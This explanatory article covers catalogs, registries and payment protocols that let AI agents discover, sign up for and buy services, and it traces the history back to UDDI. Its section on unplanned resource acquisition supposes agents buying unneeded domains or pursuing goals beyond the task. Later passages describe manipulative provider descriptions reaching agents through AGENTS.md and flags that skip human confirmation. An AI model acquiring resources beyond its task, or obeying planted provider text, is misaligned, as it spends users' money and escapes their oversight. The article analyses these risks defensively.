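# Service catalogs that let AI agents find and acquire resources themselves

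## What a service catalog gives an AI agent

A service catalog for AI agents is a list of services that software can read and search. Each entry describes what a service does, where it is and how to call it. The services may be tools, computing power, data or other agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software, such as calling tools or running commands. During 2025 and 2026, companies began linking catalogs to systems for opening accounts and making payments. An agent with access to a catalog and these systems can find a service, sign up, pay and start using it without a person having to pick the service first.

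That raises the questions of whether catalogs make it easier for agents to acquire things that nobody planned, and how far an agent can trust the information in a catalog entry.

### One task, two agents

A developer might ask an AI agent to put a small website online under a new domain name, after connecting it to a folder of files and to a hosting company where the developer already has an account. The agent can write the site and upload it, but it can't register the domain because nobody has connected it to a registrar, a company that sells domain names. So it stops and asks the developer for help. The developer compares registrars, opens an account with one, enters card details, buys the name, creates an API token (a secret string that lets software act on the account) and pastes the token into the agent's settings so that the agent can finish.

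Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, which presents a draft standard for publishing and searching catalogs, describes the same routine in general terms. A person has to find each tool, decide whether it is useful and trustworthy, connect it, and keep the connection up to date.

Cloudflare (2026), a company that sells hosting and domain names, demonstrated an agent finding and acquiring services through a catalog in April 2026. The agent started with no Cloudflare account and no Cloudflare tools. It ran a command that returned a catalog of available services from Stripe Projects, a product of the payments company Stripe, and learned from the catalog that it could register a domain with Cloudflare. By the end it had a new account, an API token, a purchased domain and a running site. The user still had to sign in to Stripe beforehand, accept Cloudflare's terms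 of service and add a payment method if Stripe had none on file. Because this was a vendor's demonstration of its own product, it shows that agents can acquire services this way but gives little evidence of how reliably they do so.

Both versions of the job contain the same five steps. What changes is who carries them out.

| Step | Agent with only the tools a developer connected | Agent with a searchable catalog |
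|---|---|---|
| Discovery: learning that a service exists and how to reach it | The developer looks for registrars | The agent queries the catalog |
| Selection: choosing one service among those discovered | The developer compares them | The agent chooses, going by the request and the user's preferences |
| Getting credentials | The developer signs up, creates a token and pastes it in | The agent requests an account and receives a token; the user accepts the terms |
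| Payment | The developer enters card details | The agent triggers the charge against a payment method the user has added |
| Use | The agent | The agent |

The third step is often called provisioning, a slightly wider term that means creating the account, credential or running resource that makes a chosen service usable. In practice, the steps can be combined. In Cloudflare's system, the request to set up a paid service already includes the means of payment, and a free service needs no payment. Cloudflare counts selection as part of discovery, but the two are better kept separate because an agent can search a good catalog and still choose badly.

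An agent may also be able to acquire resources without a catalog or the developer's help. Some agents operate a web browser through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and could in principle fill in a registrar's sign-up form. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of three decades of agent research, treats this as a fallback for services that offer no interface for agents. A catalog should therefore sometimes be compared with an agent struggling through web forms, rather than with one that can do nothing.

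### What the agent reads

A language model produces text, so a separate program has to carry out any action the text requests. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, gives a simple example. The developer supplies a tool definition, which consists of a name (get_weather), a one-line description, and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts, here a location and a unit of temperature. A tool call begins when the model writes out the tool's name and fills in the arguments. The separate program then runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

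The instructions, conversation, tool definitions and results of earlier calls must all fit in the model's context window, which limits how much it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Each connection between an AI application and an outside service used to need its own code. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to replace this custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources, and the MCP project compares it to a USB-C port. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in the standard format, and any application that follows the standard can connect to it. Petrova and colleagues write that connecting M models with N tools used to take M × N integrations and now takes M + N. For example,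 ten applications and a hundred services would need 110 integrations instead of 1,000.

The application requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, an optional free-text description and the schema for its arguments. The model uses these to choose which tool to call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification therefore describes tools as "model-controlled", and it recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The model can choose only among tools on the servers it is connected to, and a person still has to decide which servers those are.

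Agents can also hand work to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on its web domain that lists its identity, skills, address and login method. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), explains that a client can see the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not that agent's model, tools or plans. Clients therefore depend heavily on the card. Ghumare advises developers that its list of example requests is "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read the list when they decide where to send work.

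### Why loading every tool stops working

The simplest way to give an agent access to more services is to connect more servers and put every tool description into the context window, but this quickly uses a lot of tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, describes a setup with five common workplace services, whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of those tokens, and Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

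Giving an agent too many tools also leads to mistakes. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. According to its current documentation, tool choice gets worse once an agent has 30 to 50 tools.

Anthropic's solution is to give the model one search tool, which it uses to find the others. The search tool takes about 500 tokens, and a typical search adds three to five relevant definitions, which take about 3,000 more. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own feature, and both models are now old. The gain was much smaller for the better model, which suggests that confusion among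 tools partly diminishes as models improve. Token use doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on the length of the descriptions.

With this kind of search, the developer still has to supply every tool definition with each request, up to 10,000 of them. The agent is searching a private catalog and cannot find anything the developer left out. Microsoft puts the number of available tools in the hundreds of thousands. At roughly 950 tokens per tool, the average in Anthropic's five-service example, the definitions of 100,000 tools would come to about 95 million tokens. No developer is going to load that many tokens or keep such a list up to date by hand. This is why there is interest in registries, which collect entries from many publishers and make them searchable.

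### Earlier attempts

The idea is about 25 years old. In September 2000 a group of companies announced UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a set of specifications for registries of web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public registry on this model, the UDDI Business Registry. According to the *UDDI* chapter of the book *Developing Enterprise Web Services*, its supporters expected businesses to use registries to select new partners automatically and start trading with them, with many of the tasks requiring no people. The same chapter reports that companies truly using UDDI were hard to find.

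In *A Survey of Public Web Services*, Kim and Rosu checked one node of the registry every week from August 2003 to January 2004. About 1,200 services were registered. For roughly 67% of them, Kim and Rosu could not retrieve the file that describes the service's operations and message formats, which a program needs to call the service. About 16% of the rest were down, so only a little over a quarter of the listings led to a live service. Over the six months, the number of usable services shrank slightly while the number of registrations grew.

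Those services were also hard to find. In *Web Service Discovery*, Bachlechner, Lausen and colleagues (2006) found that the registry's keyword search looked only at names. Searching the descriptions might not have helped much, since most were of low quality. The registry also didn't show whether a service was running. They concluded that the public registries had never been a good source of public services and that Google covered far more of them.

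The operators closed the UDDI Business Registry on January 12, 2006. They explained in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* that the registry was meant to prove that the specifications worked across different companies' software, and that it had done so with over 50,000 replicated entries. Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* noted that people had long questioned UDDI's success. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a company blog post, was more candid than the official notice and called the registry a tragedy of the commons. Anyone could publish an entry, but nobody had direct funding to run the registry, so nobody checked quality or removed dead listings. Both accounts can be true, since the software did work and companies kept using UDDI for internal registries, where presumably somebody had a reason to maintain the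 entries.

Researchers on multi-agent systems had been building their own directories. From 1996 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardized a "Directory Facilitator", a yellow-pages service in which agents on a platform could look each other up. It also standardized a message language whose meaning it defined in formal logic. Petrova and colleagues report that these systems never spread on the open web and were poorly suited to its simple request-and-response style. Even agents that complied with the standard needed side agreements to work together.

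The Semantic Web, proposed in 2001, instead relied on publishers to annotate their pages and services with terms from shared formal vocabularies, so that fairly simple software could reason about what a service did. Petrova and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was incentives, because annotation was expensive and no business model funded it. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, were closer to the present arrangement. They gave a language model written descriptions of outside services, though the user still chose which plugins to switch on.

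### What language models changed

In 2003, a web service's description file specified the format of the messages a program should send, but not what the service was for, which a programmer had to work out. A language model can read a sentence such as "registers domain names and renews them yearly" and match it to a request for a website. Free text now serves the purpose intended for formal vocabularies, and a publisher can write it with almost no effort.

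According to Petrova and colleagues, meaning was located first in the agent platform, then in annotated data, and is now located in the model. They say that with this latest change, nobody can verify that a model reading a tool description has understood what the author meant. The author may also have written something false. A schema can show that an argument has to be text, but not that the service behind it registers domains. Under the MCP specification, applications must therefore treat a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

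Petrova and colleagues expect the next step to be cryptographically signed descriptions and automatic checks on what tools do when they run. Signatures would help against tampering and impersonation, but a signature identifies who wrote a description without showing that the description is accurate.

Language models have removed one of the two obstacles that UDDI ran into, because software can now make sense of an entry. The other is whether anyone has a reason to keep the entries accurate and remove bad ones, and better models do not settle that. If anything, bad entries can do more harm now than in 2004, when a dead listing wasted a programmer's afternoon, because an agent that believes a false listing may immediately open an account and pay.

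### Unplanned resource acquisition

Cloudflare worries about what happens if an agent using its system "goes a bit overboard" and buys dozens of domains. This would be unplanned resource acquisition, in which an agent obtains money, computing power, accounts, credentials or services that its user neither asked for nor foresaw.

A purchase can be planned without the user knowing the supplier. A user who asks for a site under a new domain name has asked for a domain, even if they have never heard of the registrar. But if the site needs a contact form, the agent may subscribe to an email-sending service to make the form work. The user did not foresee that purchase, so it is unplanned, though it serves the task and many users would be glad of it. Catalogs are designed to encourage such purchases. Cloudflare presents it as an advantage that users do not need to know what services exist or help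 choose one.

Thirty spare domains are different, because they serve no purpose of the user's. The test is whether something the user wanted explains the purchase. Some cases are less clear, such as a second domain with a different ending, which a careful business might want and a hobbyist would not. A subscription that was useful during the job can also become pointless if the agent leaves it running afterwards.

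The causes are likely to differ too. An unforeseen but useful purchase mostly means that the user's instructions were incomplete, as instructions usually are. A useless one could come from a mistake, a persuasive tool description, or an agent pursuing something other than its task. A user may also have forbidden all spending, in which case even buying the email service is a breach. Cloudflare's main answer to the worry about domains is a monthly spending limit, which caps the loss but allows useless purchases under the limit as readily as useful ones.

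## How agents find services: what the specifications say

The agent in Cloudflare's demonstration found its registrar in Stripe's catalog, so it could choose only among services Stripe had listed. Several groups have written specifications that would let an agent search much more widely. In all of them, a service's operator describes it in a standard format. The specifications differ on where the description should go, who collects it and how much an agent can conclude from it.

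The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, a document prepared for that group, compares designs from several standards bodies and open-source projects to find gaps, overlaps and conflicts among them. This section covers the designs that come up most often in connection with tools and agents.

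### The MCP Registry

The MCP project runs a central list of public MCP servers, the MCP Registry, which it launched as a preview in September 2025. A maintainer adds a server by submitting a record named server.json, which gives the server's name, a description and a version number. The record also gives the location from which an application can download the server program or, if the server runs online, the address to connect to. The registry stores only this record. The program itself stays on a software download site or on the maintainer's own machines.

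Each server's name starts with a domain name written backwards, such as io.github.alice/weather or com.acme/weather, and the maintainer has to prove control of the domain or GitHub account it refers to. For the first name, Alice logs in with her GitHub account. For the second, someone at Acme can put a public key in acme.com's DNS (Domain Name System) records and sign in with the matching private key. Only those who control a domain can change its DNS records, so a stranger can't publish as Acme, but can buy acme-tools.com and publish under that name.

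The Model Context Protocol project intends the registry mainly as a source for other registries. A marketplace for a particular AI application can copy the records and add its own information, and a company can build a private registry from the same data. Server maintainers supply the information in the original records, so a false description will reach every registry that copies the record without checking it.

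Anyone can report a server for spam, malicious code or impersonating a real service, and the registry's maintainers can then block it and take it down. Removal doesn't protect an agent that used the server before the report, and copies may remain in other registries until those registries update. The preview also came with no guarantee that data would persist. The project warned that the registry might change in incompatible ways before its full release, and the launch notice set no date for that release.

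### What an Agent Card leaves out

The fixed path for an A2A Agent Card is /.well-known/agent-card.json. A client can therefore fetch the card of a travel agent at travel.example, but only if it already knows that domain. Jimenez (2026) points this out in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and adds that checking every possible address doesn't scale beyond a single organization. A2A allows registries of cards but doesn't define a standard way to search them.

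Jimenez proposes a directory modeled on an existing one for networked devices. In that directory, devices register links that describe what they offer, and clients look them up. Each registration lapses after a set time unless renewed. If the agent version works the same way, it should clear out dead listings like those that filled UDDI, because a service that has shut down will stop renewing its entry.

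### One list for many kinds of service

A company may offer an MCP server, an A2A agent and a dataset, each with its own description format and its own registries. AI Catalog, which a working group under the Linux Foundation is developing, defines one file that can list them all. *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a thin layer above the existing registries, which would continue to operate as before.

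Each entry has an identifier, a name for people to read, a media type, and either a link to the service's own description or a copy of it. A media type is a standard label for a file format, like the "image/png" that browsers use to recognize a picture. A client that reads "application/a2a-agent-card+json" treats the linked file as an Agent Card and handles it by A2A's rules. If the client doesn't recognize a type, it can skip the entry, so new kinds of service can be added without changing the catalog format. Jones argues that using one universal format instead would require every community to agree on the details, which would be slow and probably unrealistic.

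Under the *AI Catalog* specification, a catalog file needs only a version number and a list of entries, which may be empty. The file may be at any web address. An entry can point to another catalog, so a large company might keep one catalog that links to separate ones for finance, engineering and research, or bundle an agent with the tools and data it needs.

Publishers can attach a trust manifest, which describes who published a service and the evidence for the publisher's claims. It can include a verifiable identity, a digital signature, a record of where the software came from and links to audits. Jones warns that "discovery without trust only helps unsafe systems spread faster", but the manifest is optional, and the simplest catalogs have none.

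### ARD: publishing and crawling

AI Catalog standardizes the file, and Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) adds a way for agents to search thousands of these files across thousands of websites. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) set out version 0.5 on May 28, 2026, with authors from Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Version 0.91, released on August 26 in *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), lets publishers use descriptive terms from other vocabularies and keeps earlier files valid. According to *ard-publish*, a software package that helps publishers use ARD, the design has also been at the IETF as three Internet-Drafts since October 30.

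A publisher starts by putting a catalog file on its own domain, in the .well-known folder, which websites reserve for files that software looks for. Version 0.5 named the file ai-catalog.json, but newer guides, such as *Publish an Agentic Resource Discovery Manifest with Zuplo* (martyn, 2026), use ard.json. The publisher can also advertise the file in the page's HTML, in a DNS record or in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers.

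A catalog can be very small. Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, has one with a single entry, for the search function of his personal website. Buytaert writes in *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* that the entry contains a name, a one-sentence summary, a link to a technical description of the search function and five sample requests, including "Find posts about the future of Drupal".

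Registries then crawl these files: they visit websites, download the catalogs and add the entries to an index. Every ARD registry must be able to crawl, but none has to include a particular publisher. *ard-publish* reports that one public registry visits only the domains on a list of 100,000. That registry could miss a small company outside the list, even if the company's catalog has no errors.

Some registries also accept direct submissions. *ard-publish* can send a registry the address of an MCP server, and the registry then connects to the server and indexes the tools it lists. This connection shows whether the service is running, which UDDI did not check, but the tool descriptions still come from the publisher.

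Small errors in a catalog can also hide a service. *ard-publish* lists three spellings currently in use for the media type of MCP servers. Search filters require exact matches, so an entry with an unexpected spelling can drop out of the results, and the publisher receives no error message. To help publishers check their files, Google has added an ARD check to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites, as Southern (2026) reported in September in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*.

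### Searching a registry

An agent searches by sending a request to an address that ends in /search. The request must describe the need in ordinary language and can include filters, for example for Agent Cards only or for one publisher. An entry must pass every filter, but when a filter lists several values, matching one of them is enough. The registry returns up to ten results per page by default, and the agent can raise this limit to at most 100.

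Registries can also offer counts of the entries that match a query, by type or by publisher, and an unranked list of entries for people who want to browse.

Bu and colleagues let each registry choose how to match requests to services, but they suggest some techniques. The registry could use a language model to extract requirements from the request, such as the field (travel), the skill (flight booking) and any constraints (a meal preference). It could also turn the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for "foreign exchange" can then find a service described as "forex". Registries can also embed the publishers' sample requests, so those samples have a large effect on which services an agent finds.

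Each result has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the request. The draft doesn't specify a formula, so two registries can score the same service differently.

A registry may also know about other registries. The agent can choose among three settings for using them, which the draft groups under the term federation:

| Setting | What the registry does | Who chooses the other registries |
|---|---|---|
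| auto (the default) | Searches other registries too and merges their results with its own | The registry |
| referrals | Returns its own results and a list of other registries to try | The agent |
| none | Searches only its own index | No others take part |

The auto setting is convenient, but the merged list may combine scores that aren't comparable. It also passes the request on to registries that the agent didn't choose, which could matter if the request contains confidential information. The agent can still see which registry supplied each entry, because the draft's results include a field for it.

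### Booking a flight and filing the expense

Bu and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who wants a flight to Tokyo and an expense report for the trip. The agent works for a company with its own registry and starts its search there. The examples below follow their case, with invented addresses and current-style identifiers.

```json
{
  "query": { "text": "book a flight and file the expense" },
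  "federation": "referrals"
}
```

The company's registry knows an internal agent for expenses but nothing that books flights. It returns the expense agent and refers the agent to a public registry:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:corp.example:finance:expenses",
      "displayName": "Expense reports",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "https://corp.example/agents/expenses.json",
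      "score": 94
    }
  ],
  "referrals": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:finder.example:registry:public",
      "displayName": "Public registry",
      "type": "application/ai-registry+json",
      "url": "https://finder.example/api/"
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent follows the referral and sends the public registry a second search, only for flight booking. Suppose the best result is an MCP server run by a travel company. The agent fetches the server's description from the link in the entry, connects to the server, requests its list of tools and calls the one that books flights. It then fetches the expense agent's card and sends that agent the receipt through A2A.

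ARD's role ends once the agent has the two links. The services handle logins under their own protocols, and ARD has no step for opening an account or paying for the ticket, so it can't cause an agent to buy anything on its own. It does add to the services that an agent might buy from. In this example, following the referral leads the agent to the first supplier that the company hadn't listed.

ARD also doesn't specify whether the agent should ask the user before dealing with that supplier. The introduction on the project's website, also titled *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, leaves the system's designer to decide when the agent searches, where it searches and what it does with the results. ARD therefore allows a designer to have the agent show the user three travel companies or simply book with the first.

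In the draft's own version of the example, the search text specifies only a flight-booking agent, but the top result is the corporate expenses agent, with a score of 97. The response is invented, and the mismatch is probably a drafting slip. A real registry could make the same mistake, though, and an agent that relied on the score alone would send the flight request to the expenses agent.

### What a domain name proves

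Every ARD entry has an identifier built around the publisher's domain name. In urn:air:corp.example:finance:expenses, the publisher is corp.example, "finance" is an optional category and "expenses" is the name of the service. The prefix was urn:ai in version 0.5. The maintainers changed it because the rules for such identifiers require at least three letters after "urn:", according to *ARD URN Identifier*, a set of notes on the specification. The change caused two early publishers' catalogs to fail ARD's official test. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a study by a site that covers programming interfaces, blames the project for having no numbered release for publishers to follow.

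Bu and colleagues give several reasons for using domain names in identifiers. An identifier can stay the same when a company moves a service to a different host, whereas a web address breaks. Two publishers can't accidentally use the same identifier, because they can't own the same domain. No one has to set up a new authority to hand out names.

Registries also use the domain to check who published an entry. Suppose a stranger lists a tax service under google.com. The registry compares the domain in the identifier with the identity in the trust manifest. The service must then present cryptographic proof that google.com issued that identity. The stranger can't produce that proof, so the registry rejects the entry.

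This check depends on the trust manifest, which was optional in version 0.5. In one of that draft's examples, a solo developer named Alice publishes a catalog on GitHub's free web hosting without a trust manifest. The catalog lists two services under the domains hf.co and github.com, which belong to Hugging Face and GitHub. Checking those domains would identify the companies that host Alice's work, so a registry would need some other way to confirm that the accounts named in the entries are hers.

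Even a successful check shows only that whoever controls a domain stands behind an entry. Google presented ARD partly as a way for an agent to verify that a service is safe to connect to. Proof of identity helps with that if the agent already has a reason to trust the publisher. It helps much less with unfamiliar publishers, which a search is supposed to find. Anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars, and the agent in Cloudflare's demonstration bought one itself. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles a well-known company's and pass every check with it.

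Bu and colleagues describe the identifier as permanent, but it depends on a domain that the company has to keep renewing. If the company stops renewing it, somebody else can buy the domain and publish services under the old identifiers, and those services would pass a check of the domain alone.

The trust manifest can include attestations, which are claims with supporting documents. A publisher might list a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's security controls, and link to a copy. An agent can then restrict its search to entries that list such a report. But the filter matches only the label the publisher put in the catalog, so somebody still has to open the report and confirm that it is genuine and covers the service in question. Even a sound audit of a travel company's data security wouldn't show that the company charges fair prices or books the right flight.

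The draft says developers "MUST NOT" treat the relevance score as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. API Evangelist calls this the most disciplined line in the document. Registries work out the score by comparing the user's request with text that the publisher wrote, so an honest weather service and a malicious copy of it could publish identical sentences and get identical scores.

Publishers also have good reason to write descriptions that score well. *ard-publish* recommends "send a text message to a phone number" over "unified communications API", because the first is closer to what a user would ask for. It can also show publishers how they rank for their own sample requests and who ranks above them. This advice probably makes honest catalogs easier to search, but it would work equally well for a dishonest publisher, who might then write descriptions that manipulate the agent directly.

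The rule on scores applies to agent developers. A language model that reads "score: 97" next to a service's name may still treat it as a recommendation, unless the developer removes the number or the model has learned to discount it.

### Designs built on DNS

The Linux Foundation plans to launch an Agent Name Service, which would extend DNS to give agents portable identities that others can verify, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service*. A name service is most useful when a client has already chosen an agent and needs to reach the real one, and less useful when the client has only a task, such as booking a flight. Microsoft draws the same distinction between DNS, which looks up names, and ARD, which returns a ranked list of matches. A registry could find a travel company's agent, and the name service could then confirm that agent's identity.

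Another proposal, *DNS-AID* (2026), uses the DNS records that exist today. An organization publishes a record at a standard name under its domain, and the record leads to an index of its agents. Clients then connect without a third party. DNS-AID can also use existing security extensions that protect DNS records against forgery. Without a third party, no registry can favor its own partners, but nobody is in a position to compare services or take down a malicious one.

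All of these designs are harder to use for people who don't manage a domain. *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026) points out that a small business may own a domain without knowing how to publish special records for agents, and that an individual may have only an email address on the provider's domain. The paper proposes that registries help such publishers. The registry would then have to vouch for its users' identities, which domain-based designs were meant to make unnecessary.

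### The AGNTCY directory

AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, takes a more distributed approach. Its directory calculates each record's address from the record's contents, so any change to the record produces a different address (AGNTCY, 2026). A company that has approved a service at one address can therefore tell whether the service's description has changed, which it couldn't tell from a domain name. AGNTCY also supports readable names such as example.org/my-agent, which it verifies through DNS and links to the record's address.

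The directory locates records using a distributed hash table, an index divided among many computers, each of which holds a part and can pass lookups to the others. No central operator controls it, and it keeps working when some of the computers fail. But malicious records are harder to remove, because no single operator can delete them everywhere.

AGNTCY treats its directory as complementary to ARD. In a later post, AGNTCY (2026) describes a stack in which AI Catalog supplies the format for entries, ARD supplies the search interface and the directory sits underneath. A client would search the directory with the same kind of request it would send to any other ARD registry.

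### Open publishing and approved lists

People who agree on the file format can still disagree about which services an agent should be able to find. Microsoft argues for open publishing, in which anyone can describe a service on their own domain and any registry can index it. R.V. Guha, who co-wrote ARD, took a similar approach with Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines. Microsoft's main argument draws on the early web, when some companies sorted websites into directories by hand and couldn't keep up, while search engines could. In the same way, an agent with open search could find a tool that a stranger published last week for the exact problem it needs to solve.

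Microsoft expects many registries and doesn't want a single global catalog. Some registries would cover a wide range of services, while others would focus on quality or a particular field. Microsoft sees the resulting differences in search results as an advantage. A company could search its private services together with selected public ones, and users who disliked one registry's choices could switch to another.

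The argument for approved lists starts from the company's responsibility for what its agents do. Before a company lets an agent send customer data to a travel service, somebody may need to read the contract and check where the data goes, and a search score can't replace that review. Microsoft accepts much of this argument and observes that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set".

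The products built around ARD also tend to rely on approved lists. GitHub's agent finder, which launched with the specification, lets the coding assistant Copilot look for tools while it works. It searches either GitHub's curated catalog or a company's private registry. Google's Agent Registry, a product for businesses, can also restrict which outside services an agent contacts. It can pin a tool too, fixing the approved version so that the publisher can't change it unnoticed.

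An approved list contains only what somebody has already thought to include, so it excludes services nobody anticipated, whether useful or harmful. If nobody has approved an email-sending service, an agent that needs one has to stop and ask.

Both sides have some historical support. UDDI's unfunded public registry filled up with dead entries while companies' internal registries stayed in use, which favors lists with an owner. Search engines succeeded on the open web, as Microsoft points out, but they had advertising income to pay for fighting spam. ARD leaves each registry to find its own income, so it isn't clear who would pay for that work.

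The open version has also had little use so far. In July 2026, API Evangelist found only nine publishers among 37,751 reachable domains. It also queried the four reference registries, and every referral led to another index run by the same operator. Nobody has yet shown that competing registries will refer agents to one another.

For unplanned resource acquisition, the catalog's format probably matters less than which registry an agent searches and whether that registry includes results from other registries. If a company's registry contains only approved services and doesn't search elsewhere, an agent can't find an unknown supplier through it. If it passes searches to public registries under the auto setting, unapproved services can appear in the same list as approved ones.

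Even a closed registry limits only what an agent finds through it. An agent with a web browser or a command line can search for suppliers elsewhere, and its model may supply company names from its training data. A company that wants an agent to use only listed services therefore also has to control which outside services the agent can reach, as Google's product does.

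## How agents buy and set up services: what the specifications say

In the flight example, ARD's role ended once the agent had a link to the travel company. The protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe introduced in April 2026 takes the agent from a catalog through payment to a working account. It covers only companies that have joined Stripe's network.

Cloudflare promised in April that a more official specification would follow soon. In August, Mestci (2026), in *Stripe*, a post for the hosting company Render, described the protocol as still unpublished, with a release planned for later in the summer. Outsiders know about it mostly from the companies' blog posts and Stripe's documentation.

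### From a catalog entry to a working account

The protocol uses three kinds of object, which Mestci calls accounts, services and resources. An account is a developer's or team's account with one provider, such as Cloudflare. A service is something the provider offers, with its plans and prices. A resource is the specific domain, database or server the agent gets, along with the credentials to use it. To join, a provider sets up a web address for each kind of object, and Stripe sends its requests there. Stripe fetches the list of services every ten minutes, so catalog prices should rarely be out of date.

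Registering a domain, as Cloudflare describes it, goes like this:

1. The agent runs the command `stripe projects catalog`, which returns the available services.
2. It chooses one and runs `stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain`.
3. Stripe, where the user has already signed in, confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare.
4. Cloudflare checks whether the user's email address belongs to an existing account. If not, it creates an account immediately and returns credentials. If so, the user has to approve the agent's access through OAuth, a common standard for letting software into an account without sharing the password.
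5. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can charge. The agent never sees the card number.
6. Stripe's software stores the new credentials, and the agent uses them to put the site online.

An agent therefore needs less permission to open a new account than to use an existing one. This protects existing accounts, which may hold things the user cares about. It also means that acquiring something new is often easiest for the agent.

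Stripe keeps an encrypted copy of each credential and also writes it in plain text to a settings file in the project folder. A provider stays linked until the user removes the link. Removing a single service shuts it down at the provider but leaves its credentials in the settings file, so the user has to delete those separately.

Mestci writes that the accounts belong to the developer, who can deal with each provider directly. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a skeptical commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who recalled a similar arrangement. The hosting company Fly.io had opened accounts for its customers at Sentry, a software service, and customers could reach the accounts only through Fly.io. An account like that is hard to inspect or move, which is a bigger problem when an agent opened it and the user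 barely knows it exists.

Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol and vouch for those users to Cloudflare. Cloudflare suggests that makers of coding agents do this. One request would then create an account and return a token. Cloudflare would rely on each platform to know who its users are.

### Where a person still has to act

Humans handle three steps in Cloudflare's demonstration: sign-in, terms of service and payment method. InfoQ adds a fourth, the decision to merge the agent's code into the project. It also quotes a walkthrough that places the human steps "at the points of legal and financial consequences".

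That description is fair for a first purchase but too generous for later ones, because most of these steps happen only once. Stripe advises developers who want to avoid browser pop-ups to sign in, link their providers and add a card before starting the agent. The agent can then buy from those providers without anyone opening a browser again.

Accepting the terms of service doesn't always require a person either. Stripe's command-line tool has an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms without prompting the user. Stripe's search service, Stripe Directory, includes this option in the ready-made commands it returns with its results. A search for a database, for example, returns `stripe provision neon --accept-tos --yes`. An agent that runs this command accepts the terms in the user's name, and the user may never see them.

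Stripe Directory also comes with a suggested agent setup prompt that forbids purchases without the user's explicit approval and has the agent search the web when the directory has no good match. The ban on purchases depends on the model obeying it, and the `--yes` flag in the command is meant to skip a confirmation.

Stripe is stricter with companies that build provisioning into their own products, a service it is testing with selected companies. Its guide for them, *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, says not to let a coding agent call Stripe directly. The company's server makes each request, and only after an authorized person has approved it. Creating a resource, linking a provider or raising a spending limit each requires a new approval. For anything paid, the person should see the provider, price, terms and spending limit. Just before buying, the server reloads the catalog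 and asks for approval again if any of these details have changed.

Under these rules, an agent couldn't add a service, even a free one, without someone noticing. But someone would have to answer a question at every step, which is much of the work the protocol was supposed to remove. People who see many such questions may also stop reading them.

The two products also treat text from providers differently. Stripe tells companies using the Provisioning API to treat providers' descriptions, terms and notes for language models as untrusted. The text may help explain the options, but it must not trigger requests, bypass approval or override the system's instructions. The command-line product includes a command that gathers providers' documentation into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A provider's text could therefore appear where an agent looks for instructions. Only companies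 that have joined Stripe's network can supply such text, but Stripe (2026) states in its developer terms that it doesn't screen or audit the providers' services for quality or security.

The user signs in, accepts the terms and supplies a card, but none of the human steps checks whether the agent bought the right thing. Another Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc.

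### What the monthly limit bounds

Stripe limits how much each provider can charge. In April, Cloudflare said the default limit was $100 a month per provider. Kernel, a cloud browser company in the network, wrote in documentation from May that the default was "often" $50. Stripe's current guide doesn't give a default, but users can check their own limit with `stripe projects billing show`.

Users can set a "global" limit, which applies to each provider separately, according to Stripe's main guide. With a global limit of $100 and three providers, a user can be charged $300 a month. The name is misleading because it sounds like one budget for everything, as does the wording in *projects billing*, Stripe's reference page for the command, where a limit "applies globally" unless the user names a provider.

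If every provider has the same limit, the most a user can be charged in a month is that limit times the number of providers:

| Providers with paid services | Limit of $50 each | Limit of $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 |
| 5 | $250 | $500 |
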